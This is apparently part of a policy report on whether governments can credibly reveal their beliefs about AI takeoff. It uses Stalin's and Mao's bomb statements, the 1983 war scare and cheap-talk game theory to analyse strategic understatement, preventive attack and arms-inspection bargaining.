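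Stalin does not seem to have been hiding that he wanted a bomb, since he came close to announcing it when he said the American monopoly could not last long. Eleven days before Stalin's answers appeared, Durbrow had reported a story about Soviet atomic tests near the Siberian city of Chita, which embassy staff suspected Soviet sources of inventing for foreigners. A speaker at a Moscow factory and an announcer at a variety show had also claimed that the Soviet Union had a bomb. If the embassy was right about the Chita story, someone in Moscow was hinting at a Soviet bomb in the same month that Stalin belittled the American one. Such hints would make much more sense from a government that feared looking weak than from one concealing a programme.

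Holloway's account supports this reading. Stalin expected Washington to use the bomb to put pressure on him, and became less willing to compromise for fear of seeming open to intimidation. The hints also continued in November 1947, when his foreign minister, Molotov, said that the bomb had long ceased to be a secret, although Time's *ATOMIC AGE* pointed out that American scientists had been saying so for two years. After Western reports of the 1949 test, the Soviet news agency suggested that foreigners might have noticed blasting for canals and mines, and cited Molotov's remark (Papers Past's *Grave Doubts Held*). Moscow was concealing how far the programme had got rather than its existence.

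There is also some evidence that avoiding inspection was a motive. Stalin's second remedy, a ban on using the bomb, appealed to a government that did not want inspectors. In June 1946 the American ambassador had called a Soviet proposal for atomic control "thoroughly disingenuous" because it obscured the basic issue of inspection (Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

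### What Western governments inferred

American diplomats distrusted Stalin's answers. In early October Durbrow described them as a "limited tactical move", intended to encourage Westerners who favoured appeasement and to calm Soviet citizens who feared war. The Soviet press had kept warning of American and British aggression every day since the interview. Durbrow was judging the whole interview, most of which concerned the danger of war, so his comment does not show what the embassy thought of Stalin's answer on the bomb. But in September the embassy had already advised Washington to assume that the Soviet Union might have a bomb or would soon test one.

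American intelligence analysts still got the date wrong. In October 1946 they predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. They later settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and repeated it five days before the test. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the mistake to their belief, based on pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. They had good evidence against this belief. A source at a German chemical works reported shipments of 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal, when the whole United States made no more than five tons a year. The analysts calculated that this was enough for far more uranium than they thought the Soviet Union had, but they trusted the surveys. Steury rejects a suggestion that Soviet deception had misled them.

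Stalin's remarks thus seem to have had little effect on either the diplomats or the analysts. Strict security protected the programme, as did a wrong assumption the Americans had made on their own. A government watching for a secret AI programme could make a similar mistake if it was sure its rival lacked the chips and explained away signs to the contrary.

### Mao's paper tiger

Mao made nearly the same claim a month before Stalin did. In August 1946 he told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atom bomb was a "paper tiger", frightening to look at, and that wars were decided by the people, not by one or two new weapons. But at the time Mao led a party fighting a civil war and had no bomb programme to conceal. China decided in 1955 to build a bomb and tested one in October 1964.

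Morale explains the remark much better. The United States was supporting Mao's opponents, and his followers would have had less reason to fight if they thought an American bomb could decide the war. The Chinese government also repeated the phrase in its statement on the 1964 test, when it no longer had a programme to hide, and said it still held this view. It said China had built the bomb to break the nuclear powers' monopoly.

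But the phrase never fully reflected what Mao thought. In 1956 he told colleagues that China needed the bomb to avoid being bullied. So between 1955 and 1964, a slogan coined for morale also happened to play down a weapon China was building. An outsider who knew only the slogan could not have told when its use changed, because the wording stayed the same.

### The danger of preventive attack

Stalin and Mao were both behind in nuclear weapons. A state that is ahead in AI has another reason to understate how decisive AI would be, since its rivals may otherwise attack before it finishes developing it.

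*The Manhattan Trap* derives this danger from two assumptions behind the argument for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A rival that shared these beliefs would see the leading project as a threat to its survival, since the finished system might be able to disable the rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival might then use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres or chip factories before the system was finished, hoping to keep the war limited.

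*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that the same threat could create stability. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI, by hacking or if necessary by bombing data centres, so none makes one. A state making this threat has to sound convinced that AI is decisive, because otherwise nobody will believe it would risk a war over a data centre. The state that is ahead has the opposite incentive, and would prefer its rivals to think it is building a commercial product.

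How much the leader gains by playing AI down depends on how worried its rival already is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack is sure to work, and that the rival would lose 30 by attacking and 100 by falling under the leader's power. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of falling under the leader's power is above 30 percent. The leader can therefore prevent a war by lowering that estimate from 40 to 25 percent, but not by lowering it from 90 to 60 percent, because the rival would still attack.

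*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals are misled about the status of its project, have not realised what superintelligence would mean, or expect to win. In the second case there is no reason to race them, and the third requires a dangerously close race. It also argues that deception is unlikely to work, because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.

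This is a strong objection to hiding a project but a weaker one to hiding a belief. Satellite photographs can reveal a very large data centre, but not what the government expects it to produce. According to the paper, a superintelligence project would probably look different from civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres, though this could change if developers spread training across many sites or found much more efficient methods. If the project stands out, playing it down would stop working late in the race, when the rival has most reason to attack.

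### When a warning spurs a rival

A state can also reveal how advanced its AI is by warning others of a danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this with two AI laboratories, one of which finds proof that AI has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders, for example by telling them which software to repair. But laboratories with advanced projects are more likely to find such dangers, so a competitor may infer from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up, even though the warning proves only that the danger exists.

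In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced. Speeding up lowers the competitor's payoff by 6, half of it from the extra risk of rushing when the danger is real. It also adds 10 if the other laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise, so the competitor speeds up only if it thinks the other laboratory is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. Being chased lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and a less advanced one's by 1. Publishing raises either laboratory's payoff by 4, minus the burden of verification, which varies from case to case.

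The advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often. Among laboratories that find a danger, about 18 percent of the advanced ones publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others. The competitor takes this into account, so after a warning it puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 60 percent rather than 70. It speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings. If it always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that this chance would fall to about 44 percent, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile.

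When the benefit of publishing rises from 4 to 7, more laboratories of both kinds publish, but the competitor speeds up after every warning, and the warnings end up making an accident more likely. A private channel to defenders works much better. In the example with a benefit of 4, Ding adds a private channel that reduces the risk of an accident only two-thirds as much as a public warning does. Laboratories still gain nearly as much from using it, 3.75 against 4, because most of their benefit is an outside reward they receive either way. The competitor then speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the share of advanced laboratories that report a danger, publicly or privately, rises to 31 percent.

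Ding studies companies, so applying the result to governments is an inference. It seems fair when both sides could still win, because the state with the most valuable lead would lose the most by alerting its rival. As Ding notes, the argument reverses if nobody could overturn the lead, because news of it would discourage the rival, so the leader would want to advertise it. The model also leaves out sabotage. A government that feared an attack would have another reason to stay silent, even if no rival could catch up.

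It is hard to show that a particular warning has had this effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious weaknesses in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding says we cannot tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. There is better evidence that laboratories react to news of progress. OpenAI has said it began work on a famous mathematics problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

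### The cryptography findings

Events in December 2026 showed how few people may know about an important result. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography and had told the American government. According to a New York Times report summarised by Digg (2026) in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies did not announce a pause, but said that they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

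Two companies and one government knew details that other governments did not. A government in that position could play down what AI can do, and outside experts would lack the evidence to contradict it. Nothing suggests that the US government did so, and there were good defensive reasons to keep the details private.

The existence of the findings did become public, though, so other governments now know that AI can find such weaknesses. That may be enough to start them looking, much as a warning does in Ding's model. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a state that uses secrecy to understate AI's power may not have long before others discover it themselves.

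### What understating costs

Spending is the most obvious evidence that can reveal a government expects more from AI than it admits. Stalin ran his nuclear programme in a closed country, but the calcium shipments still revealed its scale to those willing to believe the evidence. Spending on AI is easier to explain, because companies build large data centres to sell services. That explanation becomes less plausible if the state pays for the computing itself, or if developers keep their best systems off the market. Other people may also contradict the government's public position. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes the head of Anthropic calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and argues that such statements give China and Russia good reason to worry. An American president who described AI as an ordinary industry would have to explain them.

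A state that understates also weakens its case for inspecting others. State B can get a 40 percent standard by claiming that a covert lead is unlikely to be decisive. But B privately believes, as A does, that it takes 63 percent to deter cheating, and under the lower standard cheating is worth about 12 to A as well as to B. B cannot then ask for more inspectors in A's data centres without contradicting its own claim, except perhaps on safety grounds. The bargain therefore suits a state that plans to cheat first, or one that cares more about its secrets than about being cheated, but it may be a bad one for a state that intends to comply.

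Understating how decisive AI would be can backfire if the rival believes it. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a trust dilemma in which each side holds back because it understands how dangerous a race would be. A government that persuades its rival that AI is an ordinary technology removes the rival's main reason for restraint, and the rival may then build dangerous systems without intending to race.

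A state that understates how decisive AI would be fares worst if a rival discovers that it has a large AI programme. The discovery would suggest that the state had been hiding its intentions as well as its data centres. The rival's estimate of the danger could then rise past the point at which it would attack, leaving less time to negotiate than if both governments had been frank from the start. If the state had openly said that AI could be decisive, the rival would not be surprised by the programme and might already have planned for it.

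## Can statements alone reveal what a state believes?

Two governments that suspect each other of misstating their beliefs about AI takeoff could in principle ask each other, but the answers would be cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. Game theorists have worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker has a motive to mislead. Their main results come from work on war and on economic advice, so applying them to AI inspections is an inference.

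### Why rivals cannot simply ask

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting is costly. Suppose two states can either divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. Such a range exists as long as the states can divide the prize and their leaders do not like gambling.

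States may still miss this range because of private information. If A does not know how costly B would find a war, a bigger demand brings A more if B gives in, but makes B more likely to fight. Unless A greatly fears war, its best demand carries some risk of one. Asking B what it would fight over does not help. If A adjusted its demand to the answer, B would give whichever answer led to the smallest demand, however willing to fight it really was, so A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that A makes the same demand whatever B says, at least when A does not choose its demands at random.

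True warnings can fail for this reason. On 18 July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador to Russia that his country would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia.

Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians by saying its army was good, because they had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A state with strong evidence about AI might be in the same position, since its best proof that a lead would be decisive could be the method for gaining one.

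Fearon's argument depends on each side knowing something the other does not, because fully rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate. He attributes other disagreements to bounded rationality, the limits on anyone's ability to reason about a complex problem. This could well explain disagreements about takeoff, because experts who have read the same research make very different forecasts. Two governments could therefore exchange every laboratory result they had and still disagree, and neither could be sure that the other was sincere.

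### When failure means no treaty

If talks about a detection standard fail, the states usually go on as before. In the earlier example of states A and B, suppose that having no treaty is worth zero to each. B, which has more to hide, then prefers a treaty to none if the chance of detection is below 80 percent. Deterring cheating requires a chance of at least 63 percent. Any standard between those figures would suit both states, and they could easily find one if they were frank.

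If A is unsure of B's limit, it faces the trade-off Fearon describes. A might think that limit is either 80 or 67 percent. A's payoff is 16 from the stricter treaty and about 15.6 from the looser one, so it should insist on 80 percent only if it is at least 97 percent sure that B would accept. A state that gained more from strictness would accept a greater risk of rejection, and would sometimes lose a treaty both sides wanted.

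How much a government loses if talks fail also depends on the belief in dispute. A government that expects to win the race loses little, while one that expects to lose the race, or to lose control of what it builds, has much more at stake. If it admits this, its rival learns how badly it needs a deal and may hold out for better terms, so a government with these fears has another reason to understate them.

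Failed talks can also resume, as the test-ban talks did over five years. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a long future makes a treaty easier to enforce, because each side can punish cheating later, but also encourages states to hold out for better terms, because they would enjoy those terms for longer. Governments that expected takeoff soon would have less reason to hold out, but their treaty would depend less on the threat of retaliation and more on catching violations early.

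Statements about detection standards may be more informative than those in Fearon's war example. In his model, B wants the smallest possible demand whatever its costs of war. But a government that thinks a covert lead would be decisive may want stricter inspection than one that doubts it, which gives the two some reason to say different things. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* models bargaining between states that are unsure which policy the other prefers, and finds that cheap talk can then bring about peace.

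### How much a biased speaker can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard model of advice from a biased sender. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from an MIT course, sets out a simple version. A sender learns a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message about it. The listener then picks a response, a. The listener wants a to equal θ and loses (a − θ)². The sender wants a to equal θ + b and loses (a − θ − b)². Both know b.

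Complete honesty cannot last. If b is 0.1 and the listener believes every report, a sender whose θ is 0.5 will report 0.6. A listener who expects this will subtract 0.1, so the sender will add 0.2, and so on. Vague reports can last if they only place θ in one of a few ranges and the listener responds with the midpoint of the reported range. To exaggerate, a sender would then have to claim a higher range, which would raise the response by more than most senders want.

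For this to work, a sender exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be equally happy with either response. This requires each range to be 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since w must be greater than zero, N levels are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two levels and 1.2 for three, so the sender can use at most two levels. The sender can say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the listener responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. A smaller bias allows finer reports, with up to three levels at b = 0.05 and seven at b = 0.01. At b = 0.25 or more, the sender can convey nothing.

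With b = 0.1, a message that distinguishes only two levels still reduces the listener's average loss by 63 percent compared with no information, which is the best a single message can do. Talk may also convey nothing, whatever the level of bias, because the sender has no reason to make its messages meaningful if the listener ignores them all.

The sender gains nothing on average from its wish to exaggerate. The listener allows for the bias, so the average response is 0.5, the same as the average value of θ. Vague messages hurt both the sender and the listener, and before learning θ the sender would commit to telling the truth if it could.

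In arms talks, θ can stand for q, the probability a state really assigns to a covert lead being decisive. The response is the value of q that its rival uses to decide which inspections to accept. If the state wants the rival to use a value 10 percentage points above its true belief, it can credibly say only whether that belief is above or below 30 percent. The rival then learns no more from a claim of 90 percent than from a claim of 40 percent.

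If a state wants the value to be 0.1 too low, the dividing line moves to 70 percent, and the rival responds with 0.85 to "above" and 0.35 to "below". In both cases, the statement that goes against the speaker's motive covers the narrower range, so it is more precise. A government that wants to play AI down conveys the most information when it admits that AI would very probably be decisive.

Real biases could easily be too large for statements to convey even this much. In the earlier example, A and B both believed q was 0.3, but A wanted the standard that suits a belief of 0.79 and B wanted the one that suits 0.09. If each wanted the same shift at every level of belief, A's bias would be 0.49 and its statements would convey nothing. B's bias would be 0.21, and its statements could still distinguish two levels of belief, divided at 92 percent. The example is less favorable than this, because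 A wants 80 percent detection whatever it believes about AI and so has no reason to vary its statements with its belief.

The model also assumes that the listener knows the bias. A government that cannot tell whether its rival wants access or secrecy does not know whether to adjust the rival's claim downward or upward.

Longer conversations help a little. Wolitzky describes an example by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan in which b is again 0.1. The sender first says whether θ is above or below 0.2. The two sides then run a lottery that neither can rig. With probability 5/9, a sender who said "above" may also say whether θ is above 0.4. Senders with θ below 0.2 say so at the start to avoid risking the high response that follows if the lottery fails. This reduces the listener's average loss by less than 3 percent compared with a single message. The political scientists Mark Fey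 and Kristopher Ramsay have shown that with some kinds of private information, no procedure, however elaborate, can rule out war.

A state may be more credible when it says which of two things worries it more than when it says how much either worries it. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who only wants to make a sale can credibly say which of two goods is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, if a state wanted as much access as possible, its rival might believe it about whether hidden data centres worried it more than declared ones. But the state would have to value both kinds of access equally. If it hoped to copy methods from its rival's declared laboratories, it would say that those worried it most.

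### Reputation when there may be no next time

States that expect to negotiate again have a reason to protect their credibility. *The Might of the Pen* (2003) models diplomacy as cheap talk in an endlessly repeated game. In the model, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future, which makes honest diplomacy possible. Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, lists reputations for honesty among several ways private talks can inform even adversaries. Fearon also allows for this exception, provided that similar disputes recur often enough.

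A technology that might end the competition weakens this restraint. In the earlier example, B gained about 2.6 by getting the looser standard it wanted. If its rival discovers a lie half the time, and the lost credibility then reduces B's payoff by 1 in every later negotiation, B does better by telling the truth only if it expects more than about five later negotiations. If each negotiation has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, B expects nine and does better by telling the truth, but at 80 percent it expects four and does better by lying. With these invented numbers, lying becomes worthwhile once the chance that takeoff will end the series before the next round reaches about 16 percent.

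Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly does not make them safe, because the one who is shot dead cannot retaliate. Similarly, a state under its rival's control might be unable to punish its rival for an earlier lie.

Concern for reputation therefore deters sceptics about takeoff from lying more than it deters believers. A government that thinks AI is an ordinary technology expects decades of negotiations, so it has a lot to lose by falsely calling AI decisive. One that privately expects a decisive lead within two years can call AI ordinary at little risk to its reputation. On reputational grounds alone, a rival should be more suspicious of a claim that AI is ordinary than of a claim that it is decisive.

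How much a state gains from protecting its reputation for honesty depends on how many negotiations are left, and there could be many even if takeoff is near. Monthly meetings during an 18-month takeoff would give a state 18 chances to lose its credibility. Uncertainty about which meeting will be the last also encourages honesty. If both sides knew, neither would have a reputational reason to be honest at that meeting, which would remove the reason to be honest at the one before, and so on back to the first. But the most valuable lies would probably come late, when few negotiations remained in which a state could benefit from a good reputation.

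It is also hard to catch a government lying about a belief. If it says a decisive lead has a 30 percent chance, neither outcome proves that it was insincere. Historians had to wait decades to compare Stalin's public remarks about the bomb with his private ones. A government can also get an undeserved reputation for lying, as Washington did in Moscow after the confusion over how many inspections it had offered in 1962.

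Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that reputation constrains states less than many scholars suppose, even for treaty violations, which are easier to observe than lies about beliefs. They think a state that breaks one agreement damages its reputation only for certain other agreements. If the same is true of lying, a government caught misstating its beliefs about AI might still be trusted on trade, so it would have less to lose by lying. A good record in nuclear talks would also do little to show that its claims about AI were honest.

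### Telling several audiences the same thing

A government may want its rival to believe one thing and its own legislature another. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that the incentives to mislead each audience can cancel out when both hear the same statement. In their model, a speaker knows which of two situations is true, and each audience chooses between two actions. A public statement can be honest if, in each situation, the speaker does not lose overall when both audiences learn the truth.

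For example, a government might want its rival to relax and its legislature to fund a large AI programme. The invented figures below show how much the government gains if each audience learns its true belief instead of believing the opposite.

| What the government really believes | Gain if the rival learns it | Gain if the legislature learns it | Gain from honesty in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead would be decisive | −2 | 3 | 1 |
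| A lead would not be decisive | 2 | −1 | 1 |

In private, the government would always tell its rival that AI was ordinary and its legislature that AI was decisive, so neither would learn anything. In public, it would do best to tell the truth in either case, so both audiences could believe it.

This balance weakens if takeoff is so close that new money might arrive too late, because the government then has less reason to persuade legislators. Once it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the money would be useless, the expected gain drops from 3 to below 2, and a government that believes in a decisive lead does better by playing AI down. Like reputation, this restraint fails for the government that expects takeoff soonest.

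A speaker who would be honest in private may also become dishonest when a second audience is listening. Two leaders might both gain from privately correcting exaggerated fears about each other's AI programmes, but they may be unable to do so in public because each has won votes by warning about the other. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar point about summit meetings and treaty talks, where playing to the public could leave "only vacuous posturing". But privacy can also cause misunderstandings, as it did over the American offer in 1962.

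*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, provides some experimental support for these ideas. In its laboratory game, speakers conveyed more information when the theory allowed for honesty, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first. But governments have more audiences than the speakers in this game, and can send them different messages through officials, companies and leaks.

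### Whether voters punish the lie

Fearon lists domestic political backlash among the ways a leader can suffer for an announcement that proves false. A leader who publicly promises to fight and then backs down may lose support at home, so rivals have some reason to believe the promise. A statement about takeoff is different because it doesn't commit the leader to any particular action, and voters may never learn what the leader really thought.

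It is also unclear how much voters would mind their government deceiving a rival. Politicians often appeal to their country's reputation, but *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018) notes that there was very little direct evidence that the public cares about damage to it. The paper proposes that citizens do weigh such damage, but rely on their basic attitudes to foreign affairs when a situation is unclear. Some voters might admire a leader for fooling a rival. Few seem likely to object if the deception helped their country win a decisive lead, and the lie would be a minor complaint if the country lost the race.

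Domestic politics can encourage deception. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans against Serbia. Fearon explains that openness would have made Germany look like the aggressor, which could have lost the chancellor the Social Democrats' support and turned British opinion against Germany. He therefore pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until late in the crisis that Germany needed a stronger warning. A government preparing to race for a decisive lead in AI could have the same reason to tell its public that it only wanted to keep up.

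Open politics may help more by exposing private information than by punishing liars. *Lies, Defection, and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Svolik, 2006) studies agreements in which each government can gain by lying about how burdensome cooperation is for it. If political transparency determines how much the other side knows, democracies have more opportunities to make agreements. For AI, however, budgets and public hearings may leave out the most important information. For example, the details of the cryptography findings of late 2026 stayed private even in a democracy.

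A small penalty for lying would not change much. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) adds a second kind of message to Crawford and Sobel's model, one that carries a penalty for falsifying it. As that penalty shrinks, the model approaches ordinary cheap talk. If a leader who lies risks only an awkward hearing years later, the rival can at best sort the leader's claims into a few broad ranges, and if the leader's bias is large enough, the rival learns nothing from them.

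## How can an analyst tell a sincere belief from a strategic one?

When a government makes a doubtful claim about AI takeoff, lying is only one of four possible explanations. The government may be sincere but mistaken. It may have the same evidence as the analyst and reach a different conclusion because it started from different assumptions. Or it may have no single belief, because its scientists, generals and political leaders disagree.

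The right response depends on which explanation is true. New evidence may persuade a mistaken government, but it won't change what a lying one says. If officials disagree among themselves, the analyst needs to know whose belief would decide whether the state cheats. A diplomat's sincere doubts about takeoff offer little reassurance if the defence ministry expects it and could start a secret programme alone.

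### Why honest governments can keep disagreeing

A disagreement that survives years of talks can look like a sign of bad faith, and a theorem the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976 seems to support this view. The theorem applies to two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different evidence. If their current estimates of an event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal.

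A government's honest estimate reveals something about its evidence. Suppose governments A and B both start at 50 percent that a covert lead in AI would be decisive. Each runs a secret experiment that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. A's result points to a decisive lead, so its estimate rises to 80 percent. B's result points the other way, so its estimate falls to 20 percent. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out the other's result. The results cancel out, so both return to 50 percent. If they keep reporting 80 and 20 instead, one of them may be lying.

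Two governments that disagree about AI takeoff may have started from different assumptions. Suppose A thinks a decisive lead is 80 percent likely and B thinks it is 20 percent likely, and both see an experiment that points to such a lead. If both reason correctly, A's estimate might rise to 94 percent and B's to 50. Lasting disagreement is therefore evidence of bad faith only if the two governments began from the same assumptions.

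Even then the evidence can be weak. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's proof relies on several unstated assumptions, including that both people know they share a starting point and know that each revises estimates by the standard rule. Rival governments are unlikely to know these things about each other, so they could honestly disagree even if they began with the same probabilities.

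No country has been through an AI takeoff, so a government's estimate depends heavily on its starting assumptions. A government that compares AI with the Industrial Revolution may expect a lead to be decisive, while one that compares it with electricity may not. An analyst may learn more from whether the estimate changes when new evidence arrives, as B's did in the example when it moved from 20 to 50 percent. A government whose stated probability never changes may be very sure of itself, or it may be saying whatever suits it.

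Honest mistakes can also follow a pattern. The political scientist Michael Horowitz describes one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. In an early "hype period", people think a technology works better than it does. Disappointment and accidents may then produce a "trust gap", in which the technology works better than people think. With experience, expectations come to match reality. Horowitz's example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better designs were available.

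Horowitz writes about particular military uses of AI, so applying this pattern to takeoff is an extension. The pattern suggests that a government that calls AI decisive during a hype period, or ordinary during a trust gap, may be repeating a common mistake. But the analyst may be making the same mistake. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers estimated, on average, that an algorithm capable of mathematical research was about 45 years away. Their answers ranged from about 15 years to almost 85, but AI was proving new theorems within ten years.

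### How much a statement or an action should count

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state believes a covert AI lead would be decisive, and the state then publicly claims to believe it. The analyst thinks 90 percent of states with this belief would make that claim, but so would 70 percent of states without it. Out of 100 such states, 30 would hold the belief, and 27 of those would claim it. Of the other 70, 49 would claim it too. So 27 of the 76 states making the claim would be sincere, and the analyst's estimate should rise only to about 36 percent.

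Now suppose the state takes an action that 60 percent of believers would take but only 10 percent of non-believers. Of the same 100 states, 18 believers and 7 non-believers would act, so the estimate rises from 30 to 72 percent. In general, if the starting probability is p, and shares s of believers and n of non-believers would behave in this way, the new probability is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)n).

States that hold the belief are less likely to take the action than to make the statement, but the action is much better evidence of the belief because so few states that don't hold it would take the action.

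Repeating a claim adds little evidence that a state believes it, because whatever made the state say it once probably explains the other times too. An analyst who counted five statements of the same claim as five separate pieces of evidence would be too confident, putting the chance that the state believes it at 60 percent.

Seeing no action is also evidence if the analyst would have noticed one. In this example, a state that does not act has only a 16 percent chance of holding the belief. If the analyst would notice just half of such actions, seeing none lowers the estimate to 24 percent rather than 16.

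In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action that a state intends others to read, and a dishonest state can often send the same signal as an honest one. An index is behaviour, such as a secret order to a state's own officers, that observers trust because they think the state could not easily manipulate it. The statement in the example is therefore the kind of evidence that tends to be a signal, while the action is more like an index. But an index becomes less useful once a state learns that its rivals are watching for it and finds a way to fake it.

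### The war scare of 1983 and 1984

In the early 1980s Soviet officials repeatedly warned that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. They had a motive to exaggerate, because they wanted to stop the United States from basing new missiles in Western Europe. In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Moscow put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert.

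In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They treated the talk of war largely as propaganda to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements abroad. They found an ordinary purpose for each unusual Soviet activity and noted that Soviet forces as a whole were not preparing for combat. They also admitted that they knew too little about how Soviet leaders thought.

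A month later the CIA director, William Casey, sent President Reagan a list of Soviet actions that seemed harder to dismiss. The army had stopped helping with the harvest, factories had switched from making tractors to making tanks, and some soldiers were serving longer tours. Casey wanted to separate "political blustering" from acts that might also be bluster but required large sacrifices. A second estimate in August still repeated the first one's conclusion almost word for word.

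In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disputed both estimates after interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely believed the United States was seeking decisive military superiority and might then launch a sudden attack. Part of its evidence came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected in 1985 and brought documents showing that Moscow had told its spies to look for preparations for a surprise attack.

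Some American officials suspected that Moscow had meant them to find these orders, as a signal. In 1985 intelligence analysts rejected this idea, partly because Moscow could not have controlled when a leak happened or what it revealed. The orders were therefore good evidence that someone in Moscow took the danger seriously, but they did not show how seriously. Gordievsky never believed in the threat, and later thought some of his London station's reports might have fed the alarm.

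Archives opened since the Cold War suggest that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983. Miles finds in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Czechoslovak intelligence wrote little more than a page about the exercise. The Soviet Politburo's next two meetings dealt mostly with domestic matters. The KGB's system for predicting an attack was still a research project, and its list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986.

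The same archives suggest that Soviet fear of American superiority was real. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, privately told his East German counterpart that the Americans did not want to start a war. He thought they were seeking superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". Such superiority is close to what this report calls a decisive advantage. In January 1984 Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, judged that Moscow was not very nervous about an immediate war but was very nervous about the military balance five to ten years ahead.

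Matlock's judgement fits the archives better than an explanation based on either propaganda or panic. The 1984 estimates were probably right that Soviet leaders did not expect imminent war, but the analysts knew too little to be so certain. Similarly, a government might sincerely fear that its rival will gain a decisive lead in AI within ten years, but exaggerate by saying it could happen within one. Disproving the one-year claim would not show that the ten-year fear was insincere.

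Historians still disagree about the alert. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, cites an American intelligence report that one Soviet air army's alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. It also cites a 1984 Soviet military article that described NATO's exercises as hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. In an earlier collection of Soviet sources, the National Security Archive (2018) found no evidence that Moscow was about to launch, but thought the tension had made war by miscalculation more likely. State Department historians wrote in a 2021 appendix that it "remains unclear" whether the Soviet fear of a first strike was real. The department has since deleted the appendix, which the archive has republished as an *Editorial Note*.

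Drawing on the dispute, Torigian (2021) warns in *Article Review 1024* that American documents can show that American officials believed Moscow was afraid, but not that it was. The reassuring evidence also has gaps. Much of it comes from Moscow's allies or later interviews, because the KGB's archives have never been generally open.

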